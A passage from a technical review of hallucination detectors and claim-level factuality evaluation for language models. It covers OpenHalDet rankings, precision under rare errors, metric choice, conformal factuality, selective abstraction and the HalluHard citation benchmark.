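Black-box detectors use only text, so they work with any chatbot. The simplest prompts the model to state its confidence. SelfCheckGPT has the model answer the question several more times. In one version, a second model estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts each sentence of the original answer. The detector averages these probabilities for each sentence and uses the highest average as the risk score, so one badly contradicted sentence is enough to flag the whole answer.

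Gray-box detectors also use token probabilities. They include perplexity, the model's verdict on its own answer, and the standard version of semantic entropy.

White-box detectors read the model's internal activations, which usually requires an open model. SAPLMA is a probe trained on labelled answers. MIND also trains on activations but needs no human labels. CCS, which also needs no labels, looks for a direction in the activations that assigns opposite truth values to the two statements in each contrasting pair.

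Detectors differ in the other information they use as well as in their access to the model. A judge that compares an answer with a supplied document is given only text, but the document may be more useful than any activation. SAPLMA also has the advantage of labelled examples, which perplexity lacks.

### OpenHalDet and whether rankings hold

Earlier papers tested their detectors on different models, questions and prompts, so their numbers can't be compared. Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B). For each model and dataset, every detector scored the same answers against the same labels. Detectors that need extra samples all used the same five. Those that need training trained on 60 percent of each dataset, with 20 percent kept for validation and 20 percent for testing.

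These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. "Documents" refers to answers based on retrieved text, from RAGTruth's questions.

| Detector | Access | Questions | Documents | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | text | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | text | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
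| Perplexity | probabilities | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy | probabilities | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| CCS | activations | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| MIND | activations | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| SAPLMA | activations | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Li and colleagues conclude that no family of detectors dominates. With Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, the average AUROC was 0.665 for gray-box detectors, 0.661 for black-box ones and 0.659 for white-box ones. But these averages mix strong and weak methods, and in practice people deploy individual detectors rather than whole families. The best detector was one that reads activations in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and scenario (the six scenarios in the table plus science and multilingual questions), and on all seven datasets they tried with the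 much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

The top of the ranking is also fairly stable across the four models. Averaged over all the datasets, MIND scored between 0.74 and 0.76 and SAPLMA between 0.73 and 0.78. The order below them varies considerably. A probe that predicts semantic entropy from activations averaged 0.78 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.62 on Qwen3 8B. On the same two models, perplexity detected errors in mathematics with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.63. A probe on activations is therefore a reasonable first choice for a new task, but the runner-up on one model may not do well on another.

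Some of the shifting is noise. The HumanEval programming test had only 33 answers for Llama 3.2 3B. The model's verdict on its own code had an AUROC of 0.87 (95 percent interval 0.73 to 0.97), and SAPLMA's interval was 0.56 to 0.94. On Qwen3 8B, all the HotpotQA scores are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the test contained only around a hundred pairs of right and wrong answers. Without HotpotQA, SAPLMA's lead over MIND on questions with this model shrinks from 5.5 points to 0.9.

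Other features of the set-up affect the numbers as well:

- GPT-4o-mini supplied all the labels, even for computer programs, which a test could have run. Li and colleagues dropped the abstentions.
- They also fixed each score's direction using the test answers. A score with an AUROC of 0.40, which would mislead a user, therefore appears as 0.60, and none of the reported values falls below 0.50.
- Semantic entropy does much worse here than in earlier work. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B it scored 0.79, while Phillips and colleagues got 0.88 with the same model. The samples, the grouping step or the labels could be responsible.

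Detectors that learn from labels also had the advantage of training and testing on the same dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT probe, trained on a question set called HaluBench, had an AUROC of 0.80 on new HaluBench answers but between 0.48 and 0.60 on five other datasets.

The two studies disagree about RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call it unsolved and report a score of 0.46 for SAPLMA, no better than chance, while Li and colleagues found 0.70 to 0.78. (*PARALLAX* also claims that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but its own results include a 0.78 and a 0.39.) The results probably differ because of who wrote the answers. RAGTruth's human labels belong to answers by older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so a study that uses those labels has to read the activations of a different model as it processes text it didn't write. In OpenHalDet, each model wrote its own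 answers.

Running time may decide the choice between detectors of similar accuracy. On one graphics processor, perplexity and SAPLMA each took about 5 seconds per 100 answers, while SelfCheckGPT took over 7 minutes because it has to generate extra samples. SAPLMA's figure does not include the time needed to label its training answers.

### When false answers are rare

In most detection tests, between 18 and 50 percent of the answers are hallucinated. A good model answering everyday questions may hallucinate far less often, which lowers a detector's precision, just as rare unanswerable questions lower the precision of abstentions.

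Let t be the share of false answers that a detector catches, f the share of true answers that it wrongly flags, and r the share of all answers that are false. Then

precision = t × r / (t × r + f × (1 − r))

Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of false answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of true ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are false, it flags 400 false answers and 50 true ones, so its precision is 0.89. If only 50 are false, it flags 40 false answers and 95 true ones, so its precision falls to 0.30.

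| False answers | Correctly flagged, per 1,000 | Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 0.07 |

The detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10 percent to about 1 percent to reach a precision of 0.8 when 5 percent of answers are false. Detectors tested on natural errors fall well short of this. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge in Chen and colleagues' experiment caught 86 percent of the hallucinated answers in RAGTruth and, by calculation, wrongly flagged about 20 percent of the other answers. Its precision was 0.48 on RAGTruth and would be 0.18 if 5 percent of answers were hallucinated.

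False alarms also distort leaderboards that use a detector to rank models, such as the summarisation leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which Bang and colleagues recommend for intrinsic hallucinations. The rate that such a leaderboard measures is

measured rate = f + (t − f) × true rate

With the example detector, a model that hallucinates in 5 percent of its summaries would have a measured rate of 13.5 percent, and one that hallucinates in 2 percent would have a measured rate of 11.4 percent. Both figures consist mostly of false alarms. If the better model's style raised the detector's false-alarm rate on its summaries from 10 to 13 percent, it would rank below the worse model.

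### Which measure to report

AUROC doesn't depend on how common false answers are, which is why Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose it for comparing detectors across datasets. It is less useful for deciding whether a detector is good enough for a particular job.

Two hypothetical detectors rank the same set of answers, 5 percent of which are false, from most to least likely to be false. Detector A puts 30 percent of the false answers at the top and orders all other answers at random. Detector B puts 30 percent of the true answers at the bottom and orders all other answers at random.

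| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| False answers caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | 31% | 1% |
| True answers flagged when catching 95% of false ones | 93% | 67% |

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold loosens. The area under it suits a team that reviews flagged answers and wants to know how many of them are actually false. A random ranking scores roughly the share of false answers, here 0.05, so the area is hard to interpret unless that share is reported too. F1 also depends on that share. Flagging every answer in HaluEval gives an F1 of 0.67, but on RAGTruth the same score was the best result of any detector.

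A fixed false-alarm rate suits a system that blocks or marks answers automatically, because every false alarm blocks or wrongly marks a good answer. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) treats detection as a hypothesis test, which traditionally means fixing the false-alarm rate first and then measuring how many hallucinations are caught. Setting the threshold requires only true answers. With 1,000 of them, a developer who wants at most 1 percent false alarms can choose the threshold that flags the ten the detector scores as riskiest. The rate will hold approximately for new answers that resemble those 1,000.

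If the main danger is missing a false answer, it makes more sense to fix the share of false answers caught and report the false alarms, as in the table's last row. Detector B is then better because it can safely clear some answers without human review.

### Can a detector learn from true statements alone?

Labels are expensive, so a detector that learned only from correct text would be very attractive. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, argue that this is usually impossible. Their argument has five premises:

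1. There is a list of possible worlds. Each world is a set of true statements, and every other statement is false in it.
2. The detector can look up whether a statement is true in any given possible world, but doesn't know which world is the real one.
3. It receives true statements about the real world one at a time, in any order, and every true statement turns up eventually. It never receives a statement labelled false.
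4. The language model is a set of statements that it can produce, and the detector can check whether any given statement is in the set.
5. After each new statement, the detector guesses whether the model's set contains a falsehood. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists if and only if one can work out which world is the real one from the true statements alone. Dana Angluin established in 1980 when this is possible, and few collections of worlds meet her condition.

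To see the difficulty, suppose that all statements are numbered and that either all of them are true or exactly one is false. The model can produce every statement. An adversary starts listing true statements in order. If every statement is true, the detector must at some point guess that the model never errs. The adversary then holds back the next statement and keeps listing the others. The missing statement could be the false one, so the detector must eventually switch to guessing that the model errs. The adversary then lists the missing statement and repeats the process with another. Every statement is eventually listed, so all of them are true and the model never errs, but the detector's guess changes infinitely often.

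In one direction of the general proof, a detector that can identify the real world only has to search for a statement that the model produces and that is false in that world. In the other, one can use a working detector to identify the real world by treating each possible world as a model. The list of true statements rules out worlds that lack one of them, and the detector rules out worlds that contain a falsehood. Eventually, the first world that passes both checks is the right one.

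Karbasi and colleagues' example of an impossible case is mistaken, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. In the example, statements are whole numbers, and each possible world consists of the multiples of some number. The greatest common divisor of the numbers listed so far must settle on the true world's number after finitely many steps, which identifies the world and makes detection possible.

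Labelled errors remove the obstacle. Suppose the detector eventually receives every statement, true or false, with a correct label. It checks whether the model can produce any statement labelled false, and when it finds one, it guesses that the model errs. If the model can produce a falsehood, the detector will eventually find it. If the model can't, the detector never guesses that it errs. This method works for every countable list of worlds, but it is close to looking up the answer, because the detector never has to judge a statement whose label it hasn't seen.

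The theorem is about whether a model ever errs, while the detectors in OpenHalDet estimate whether a particular answer is false. The theorem also requires guesses that are eventually perfect, so it doesn't rule out a detector with an AUROC of 0.9. Karbasi and colleagues suggest that detection should be even harder in practice, because their simplifications mostly help the detector. But one simplification, treating the model as a set of statements with no probabilities or activations, leaves out the evidence that perplexity, semantic entropy and MIND use to find errors without labelled examples.

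They leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it still works when some labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues' results give a little evidence on the second question. When about 15 percent of the training labels were wrong, their fine-tuned detector's F1 on TRIVIA+ fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.638, depending on how they introduced the errors.

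## Long answers judged claim by claim

A single right-or-wrong label suits a date or a name, but a biography can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Suppose a biography makes 30 independent claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being right. The chance that all 30 are right is 21 percent, so a strict grader would reject most such biographies. It would also give a biography with one wrong date the same label as one that is invented throughout. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, checked GPT-4's biographies of 50 people and found that only about a quarter were free of unsupported claims. Withholding the other biographies would have removed a lot of accurate text.

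Evaluators therefore split a long answer into claims, check each one and report the share that fail.

### Splitting and checking

FActScore, a 2023 benchmark that asks for biographies of notable people, made this method popular. It breaks each biography into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each one against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. LongFact followed in 2024 with questions on 38 subjects, including astronomy and computer science.

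LongFact's checker, SAFE, first has a language model rewrite the answer as claims that make sense on their own. For example, the model replaces the pronouns in "she won it in 1910" with the names of the woman and the prize. For each claim, the model writes a Google query and uses the short extracts that come back to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

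SAFE never opens the pages it finds, so it can reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a checker that downloads whole pages and PDFs, selects the most relevant 1,500 words or so, and runs up to five rounds of searches until it has enough evidence. They compared both checkers with two postgraduate annotators who had read the cited research papers. The new checker matched the annotators' consensus on whether a source supported a claim in 87.9 percent of cases, compared with 81.8 percent for SAFE, a difference of about seven claims out of just over 120. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time.

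A claim can be true even if a checker finds no support for it. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses a checker that searches Wikipedia and counts a claim as an error if it finds no evidence for or against it. The model is therefore penalized for true details that are too obscure for the checker to verify.

The error rate also depends on how the answer is split into claims. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" contains three claims if the date counts as one, and five if the day, month and year are separate. If only the year were wrong, the error rate would be 33 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second. Mohri and Hashimoto note that there is no agreed way to split a text.

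The older questions have become easy for strong models. When OpenAI tested seven of its models without web access around the time of GPT-5, six had hallucination rates of 2.3 percent or less on LongFact's questions about concepts. Rates on FActScore's biographies still ranged from 3.7 to 37.7 percent.

### Coverage and risk for claims

The definitions of coverage and selective risk carry over if claims replace questions:

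claim coverage = claims kept / claims in the original answer

claim risk = false claims kept / claims kept

Suppose a model writes ten claims about an imaginary engineer and gives each a confidence score.

| Claim | Confidence | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She was an engineer | 0.99 | true |
| 2. She was British | 0.97 | true |
| 3. She designed bridges | 0.95 | true |
| 4. She worked mainly in Scotland | 0.90 | true |
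| 5. She studied in Glasgow | 0.85 | false |
| 6. She wrote a textbook | 0.80 | true |
| 7. She was born on 4 May 1871 | 0.60 | false |
| 8. She won a medal in 1910 | 0.50 | true |
| 9. She had three children | 0.45 | false |
| 10. She died in Leeds | 0.40 | true |

The full answer has a claim risk of 30 percent. A threshold of 0.7 removes the last four claims, two of them false. One of the six remaining claims, the university town, is false, so the risk falls to 17 percent and coverage is 60 percent. The reader also loses two true claims, the medal and the place of death.

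Coverage overstates the loss here, because half of the removed claims were false and a reader is better off without them. The filter kept five of the seven true claims, or 71 percent. A perfect filter would remove only the three false claims, leaving coverage at 70 percent, so full coverage isn't the goal.

An evaluator also has to decide how to combine answers of different lengths. If one answer makes two claims, both false, and another makes 18, all true, the risk is 10 percent when all the claims are pooled but 50 percent when it is calculated for each answer and then averaged. Pooling measures how reliable a typical claim is, while averaging gives each question the same weight.

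### Whether claims should count equally

If all claims count equally, a model can lower its risk by padding its answer. Adding eight trivial truths to the engineer's biography, such as that she was a person and had parents, would lower the risk from 3/10 to 3/18, or 17 percent. That is the same risk as after filtering, but all three false claims would remain. A very short answer can also avoid errors by saying almost nothing.

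Fan and colleagues try to limit the effect of length by randomly sampling five claims from each response. This stops long answers from dominating the average, but trivial claims still count as much as informative ones.

Goren and colleagues instead weight each claim by its information, which they measure by how many people or things the claim could describe. For the claim that Alan Turing was born in London, they count the people in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and then those recorded as born in London:

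information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that type)

The claim that someone was born in London has an information score of about 0.39, because 20,313 of the 12,352,844 people in Wikidata were born there. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28, while "is a person" fits everyone and scores 0. Coverage is the total information in the revised answer divided by the total in the original, so padding the revised answer with trivial truths adds almost nothing to its coverage.

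The measure gives rarer claims more weight, even when they are less important. The name of the engineer's dog would probably score higher than her profession. The score also doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, so a precise falsehood adds as much information as a precise fact, and removing the falsehood lowers coverage. Goren and colleagues compared the measure with web research and human judgments, and consider it suitable for their experiments but not a universal definition. They recommend defining risk and coverage specifically for medical or legal applications, which makes sense because a wrong dose matters far more than a wrong birthplace.

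The weights apply only to coverage. The risk calculation still counts every claim equally, so replacing a false birth date with "born in the 1870s" removes a whole error, and the lost detail lowers only coverage.

### Dropping, hedging and blurring

A model that is unsure of one claim can abstain from that claim alone. Suppose the engineer was really born in 1872. There are three ways to handle the doubtful birth date:

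| Method | Resulting text | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | no birth date | one error fewer, all its information lost |
| Hedge it | "She was probably born on 4 May 1871" | depends on the checker |
| Make it less specific | "She was born in the 1870s" | one error fewer, some information kept |

Hedging preserves the most detail but is the hardest to score. A checker that ignores "probably" will mark a hedged claim false if it turns out to be wrong, while one that excuses every hedged claim lets a model avoid all penalties by hedging everything. A fairer method would treat "probably" as a confidence level and test its calibration by checking how often claims with that hedge are right. This requires many hedged claims, because a claim can be wrong even when "probably" was the right word.

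Making a false claim less specific can make it true. Goren and colleagues give the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which said in a 2023 demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had done so nearly two decades earlier. Without the words "very first", the statement would have been true and still informative.

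### Selective abstraction

Goren and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called selective abstraction. The model writes an answer, splits it into claims and gives each a confidence score. For every claim that scores below a threshold, it writes progressively less specific versions and scores those too. The system picks the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies. Finally, the model combines the remaining claims into a readable text.

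For the engineer's birth date, the versions might be "4 May 1871" with a confidence of 0.60, "1871" with 0.65 and "the 1870s" with 0.90. At a threshold of 0.7, the system would choose "the 1870s". If it also found true but vaguer versions of the other three doubtful claims, the answer would still have ten claims, only one of them false. The risk would be 10 percent, compared with 17 percent if the four doubtful claims were dropped. Part of that improvement comes from the larger number of claims, as with padding, so a fair comparison must hold the amount of information constant.

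The study does this with risk-coverage curves, with coverage measured as information. It tested five models on 183 biography prompts from FActScore and 76 prompts from LongFact. The table compares selective abstraction with removing low-confidence claims. A lower area under the curve (AURC) is better.

| Model | FActScore, removal | FActScore, abstraction | Improvement | LongFact, removal | LongFact, abstraction | Improvement |
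|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.116 | 0.075 | 35.6% | 0.140 | 0.125 | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.604 | 0.446 | 26.3% | 0.364 | 0.290 | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.710 | 0.590 | 16.8% | 0.324 | 0.279 | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.470 | 0.403 | 14.2% | 0.158 | 0.140 | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 0.459 | 0.411 | 10.5% | 0.303 | 0.273 | 9.9% |

Abstraction did better in all ten comparisons. The headline figure of 35.61 percent is for GPT-5.2 on FActScore. It is the largest relative gain but the smallest absolute one on that benchmark, because GPT-5.2 made few errors to begin with. The average gains were 20.7 percent on FActScore and 13.2 percent on LongFact.

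Much of the benefit seems to come simply from letting the model rewrite doubtful claims. Goren and colleagues also asked the models to revise each low-confidence claim freely, without an ordered series of versions. Selective abstraction was only 7 to 8 percent better than this on average, and very slightly worse for gpt-oss-120b on FActScore. Telling a model in advance to be only as specific as its confidence allowed worked less well, with risk 12 percentage points higher on FActScore and 10 points higher on LongFact at the same coverage. Adding a numerical threshold to that prompt gave no useful trade-off, much as Moon found with short answers.

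The fact-checker, which runs on gpt-oss-120b, had a precision of 92 percent and a recall of 90.5 percent on 500 hand-labelled claims. Its mistakes could account for a good part of the measured risk of a model as accurate as GPT-5.2. It also graded gpt-oss-120b's own answers, so the same factual error could affect both an answer and its grade, although the use of evidence from Wikipedia limits this problem.

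Human and model judges generally preferred the revised answers to the originals, although less detail might make the answers less useful. The strength of this preference depended on the model that wrote the text.

### Conformal factuality

Lowering the share of false claims doesn't ensure that an answer has none. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, sets a threshold so that the remaining text is entirely correct with a chosen probability, such as 80 percent.

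The developer needs some labelled answers for calibration. For each one, the safe threshold is just above the confidence of its most confident false claim. For the engineer's biography that is just above 0.85, which leaves the first four claims. The developer then sorts the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where α is the allowed share of answers containing an error. With nine calibration answers and α = 0.2, k is 8. If the new question is exchangeable with the other nine, its safe threshold is equally likely to hold any of the ten places in the combined order. There is therefore an 80 percent chance that it is no higher than the eighth calibration threshold, in which case the remaining text has no false claims.

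The basic conformal argument, which fails for selective risk, works for whole answers because removing more claims can never introduce an error. An empty answer also counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't limit how much text is removed.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. Their best practical confidence score counted how many of five additional samples contained a given claim.

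| Task | Rise in the share of wholly correct answers | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | from about 25% to 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions, with long answers | about 15 points | about a quarter |
| MATH problems | about 15 points | about a tenth |

Filtering made the biographies much more reliable but much shorter. One about Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, a Romanian political activist, kept his dates, nationality, profession and region of origin, but lost his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian. Another answer had listed four people named John Estes, and only the blues musician remained. Everything left was true, but the reader could no longer tell that the name was ambiguous.

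The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and questions, so any single calibration set may do worse. When the researchers repeatedly split the 50 questions into halves for calibration and testing, the share of wholly correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. They also tried allowing a fixed fraction of claims to be false, but this preserved little additional text.

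Removing individual claims is riskier in a chain of reasoning, where a later step may depend on a removed one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to reasoning. It points out that the original method treats an answer as factual if the truth implies each remaining claim separately. By that standard, a proof with a missing step could still pass.

### Quoted scripture, span by span

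A quotation can't be made vaguer and remain a quotation, so a system with low confidence in one has to withhold it or send it to a person. *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) presented a competition on hallucinations about Islamic content. The tasks included finding Qur'anic verses and Hadiths (reported sayings and deeds of the Prophet Muhammad) in a model's text, deciding whether each quoted span was accurate, and correcting the errors. One entry, described in *BurhanAI at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task* (Al Adel, Soliman and colleagues, 2025), judged the accuracy of quotations correctly 88.6 percent of the time.

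The competition required a label for every span. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (2026), Rushdi, Khan and Akengin added the option to abstain. Their system collected seven model outputs for each span and abstained when too many differed from the majority. On one subtask's development set, abstaining on 14 percent of spans was enough to raise accuracy on the rest above their reference score from the competition's leaderboard. When the system abstained on 44 percent, 94 percent of the remaining labels were correct.

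They chose the threshold on separate calibration data using a Clopper–Pearson bound, as *COIN* does for short answers, but corrected the bound for the number of thresholds tried. For example, with 20 thresholds and a 5 percent allowance for failure, each threshold would have to pass a test with an allowance of 0.25 percent. This method limits the share of wrong labels with high probability, but it leaves nearly half the spans unlabelled. The test labels aren't public, so the leaderboard scores come from different data and the comparison with them is only approximate.

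### HalluHard and cited sources

HalluHard, released in February 2026, checks whether a model's sources support what it writes. Fan and colleagues prepared 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model, playing the user, then asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims, except in programming, where citations are less common.

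Fan and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if its cited source can't be found or doesn't support it. In one example, a response cites the real SimpleQA paper but describes its questions as time-sensitive, when they were meant to have answers that don't change. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the three subjects where they checked citations, and checked up to five claims per response. In programming, they used all 200 conversations and counted a whole response as hallucinated if it invented a package, function or argument.

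| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Web search greatly reduced hallucination rates in research and medicine, but slightly raised them for GPT-5.2 in law and for Opus in programming. The average is a little hard to interpret because it combines shares of claims with shares of whole responses.

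These rates are far above the roughly 1 percent that the GPT-5 family can reach on LongFact, partly because the tests measure different things. HalluHard covers less familiar material and counts a true claim as hallucinated if the cited source doesn't support it. The 84 percent rate for Opus on research questions therefore doesn't mean that 84 percent of its claims were false.

Search mostly eliminated invented sources. On research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1 to 6.4 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6 to 7.0 percent for Opus. The share whose content the source didn't support also fell, from 73.8 to 51.6 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9 to 29.5 percent for Opus, but remained much higher than the share with faulty references. Fan and colleagues suggest unsupported claims remained common partly because models often couldn't open the PDFs of the papers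 they found. A reader who checks only that a cited paper exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first response reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates tended to rise with each turn in the subjects that required citations. They fell in programming, probably because follow-up questions narrowed the task.

HalluHard measures claim risk but not coverage, so it doesn't penalize a model for making fewer claims. But GPT-5.2 improved on legal questions without doing so. Its hallucination rate fell from 46.4 percent without reasoning to 25.7 percent at the highest reasoning effort, while the number of claims available for checking rose from 1,267 to 1,477. Opus's rate stayed at about 45 percent at every effort level.

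Fan and colleagues also gave models 350 short questions to see when they would abstain. The models often declined questions about invented artworks and papers but tended to make up answers about real but obscure ones. The researchers suspect that models have seen just enough about an obscure paper to prompt a guess. If so, a test that uses only invented items, such as HalluLens's NonExistentRefusal, would make models look more cautious than they are with real but obscure subjects.
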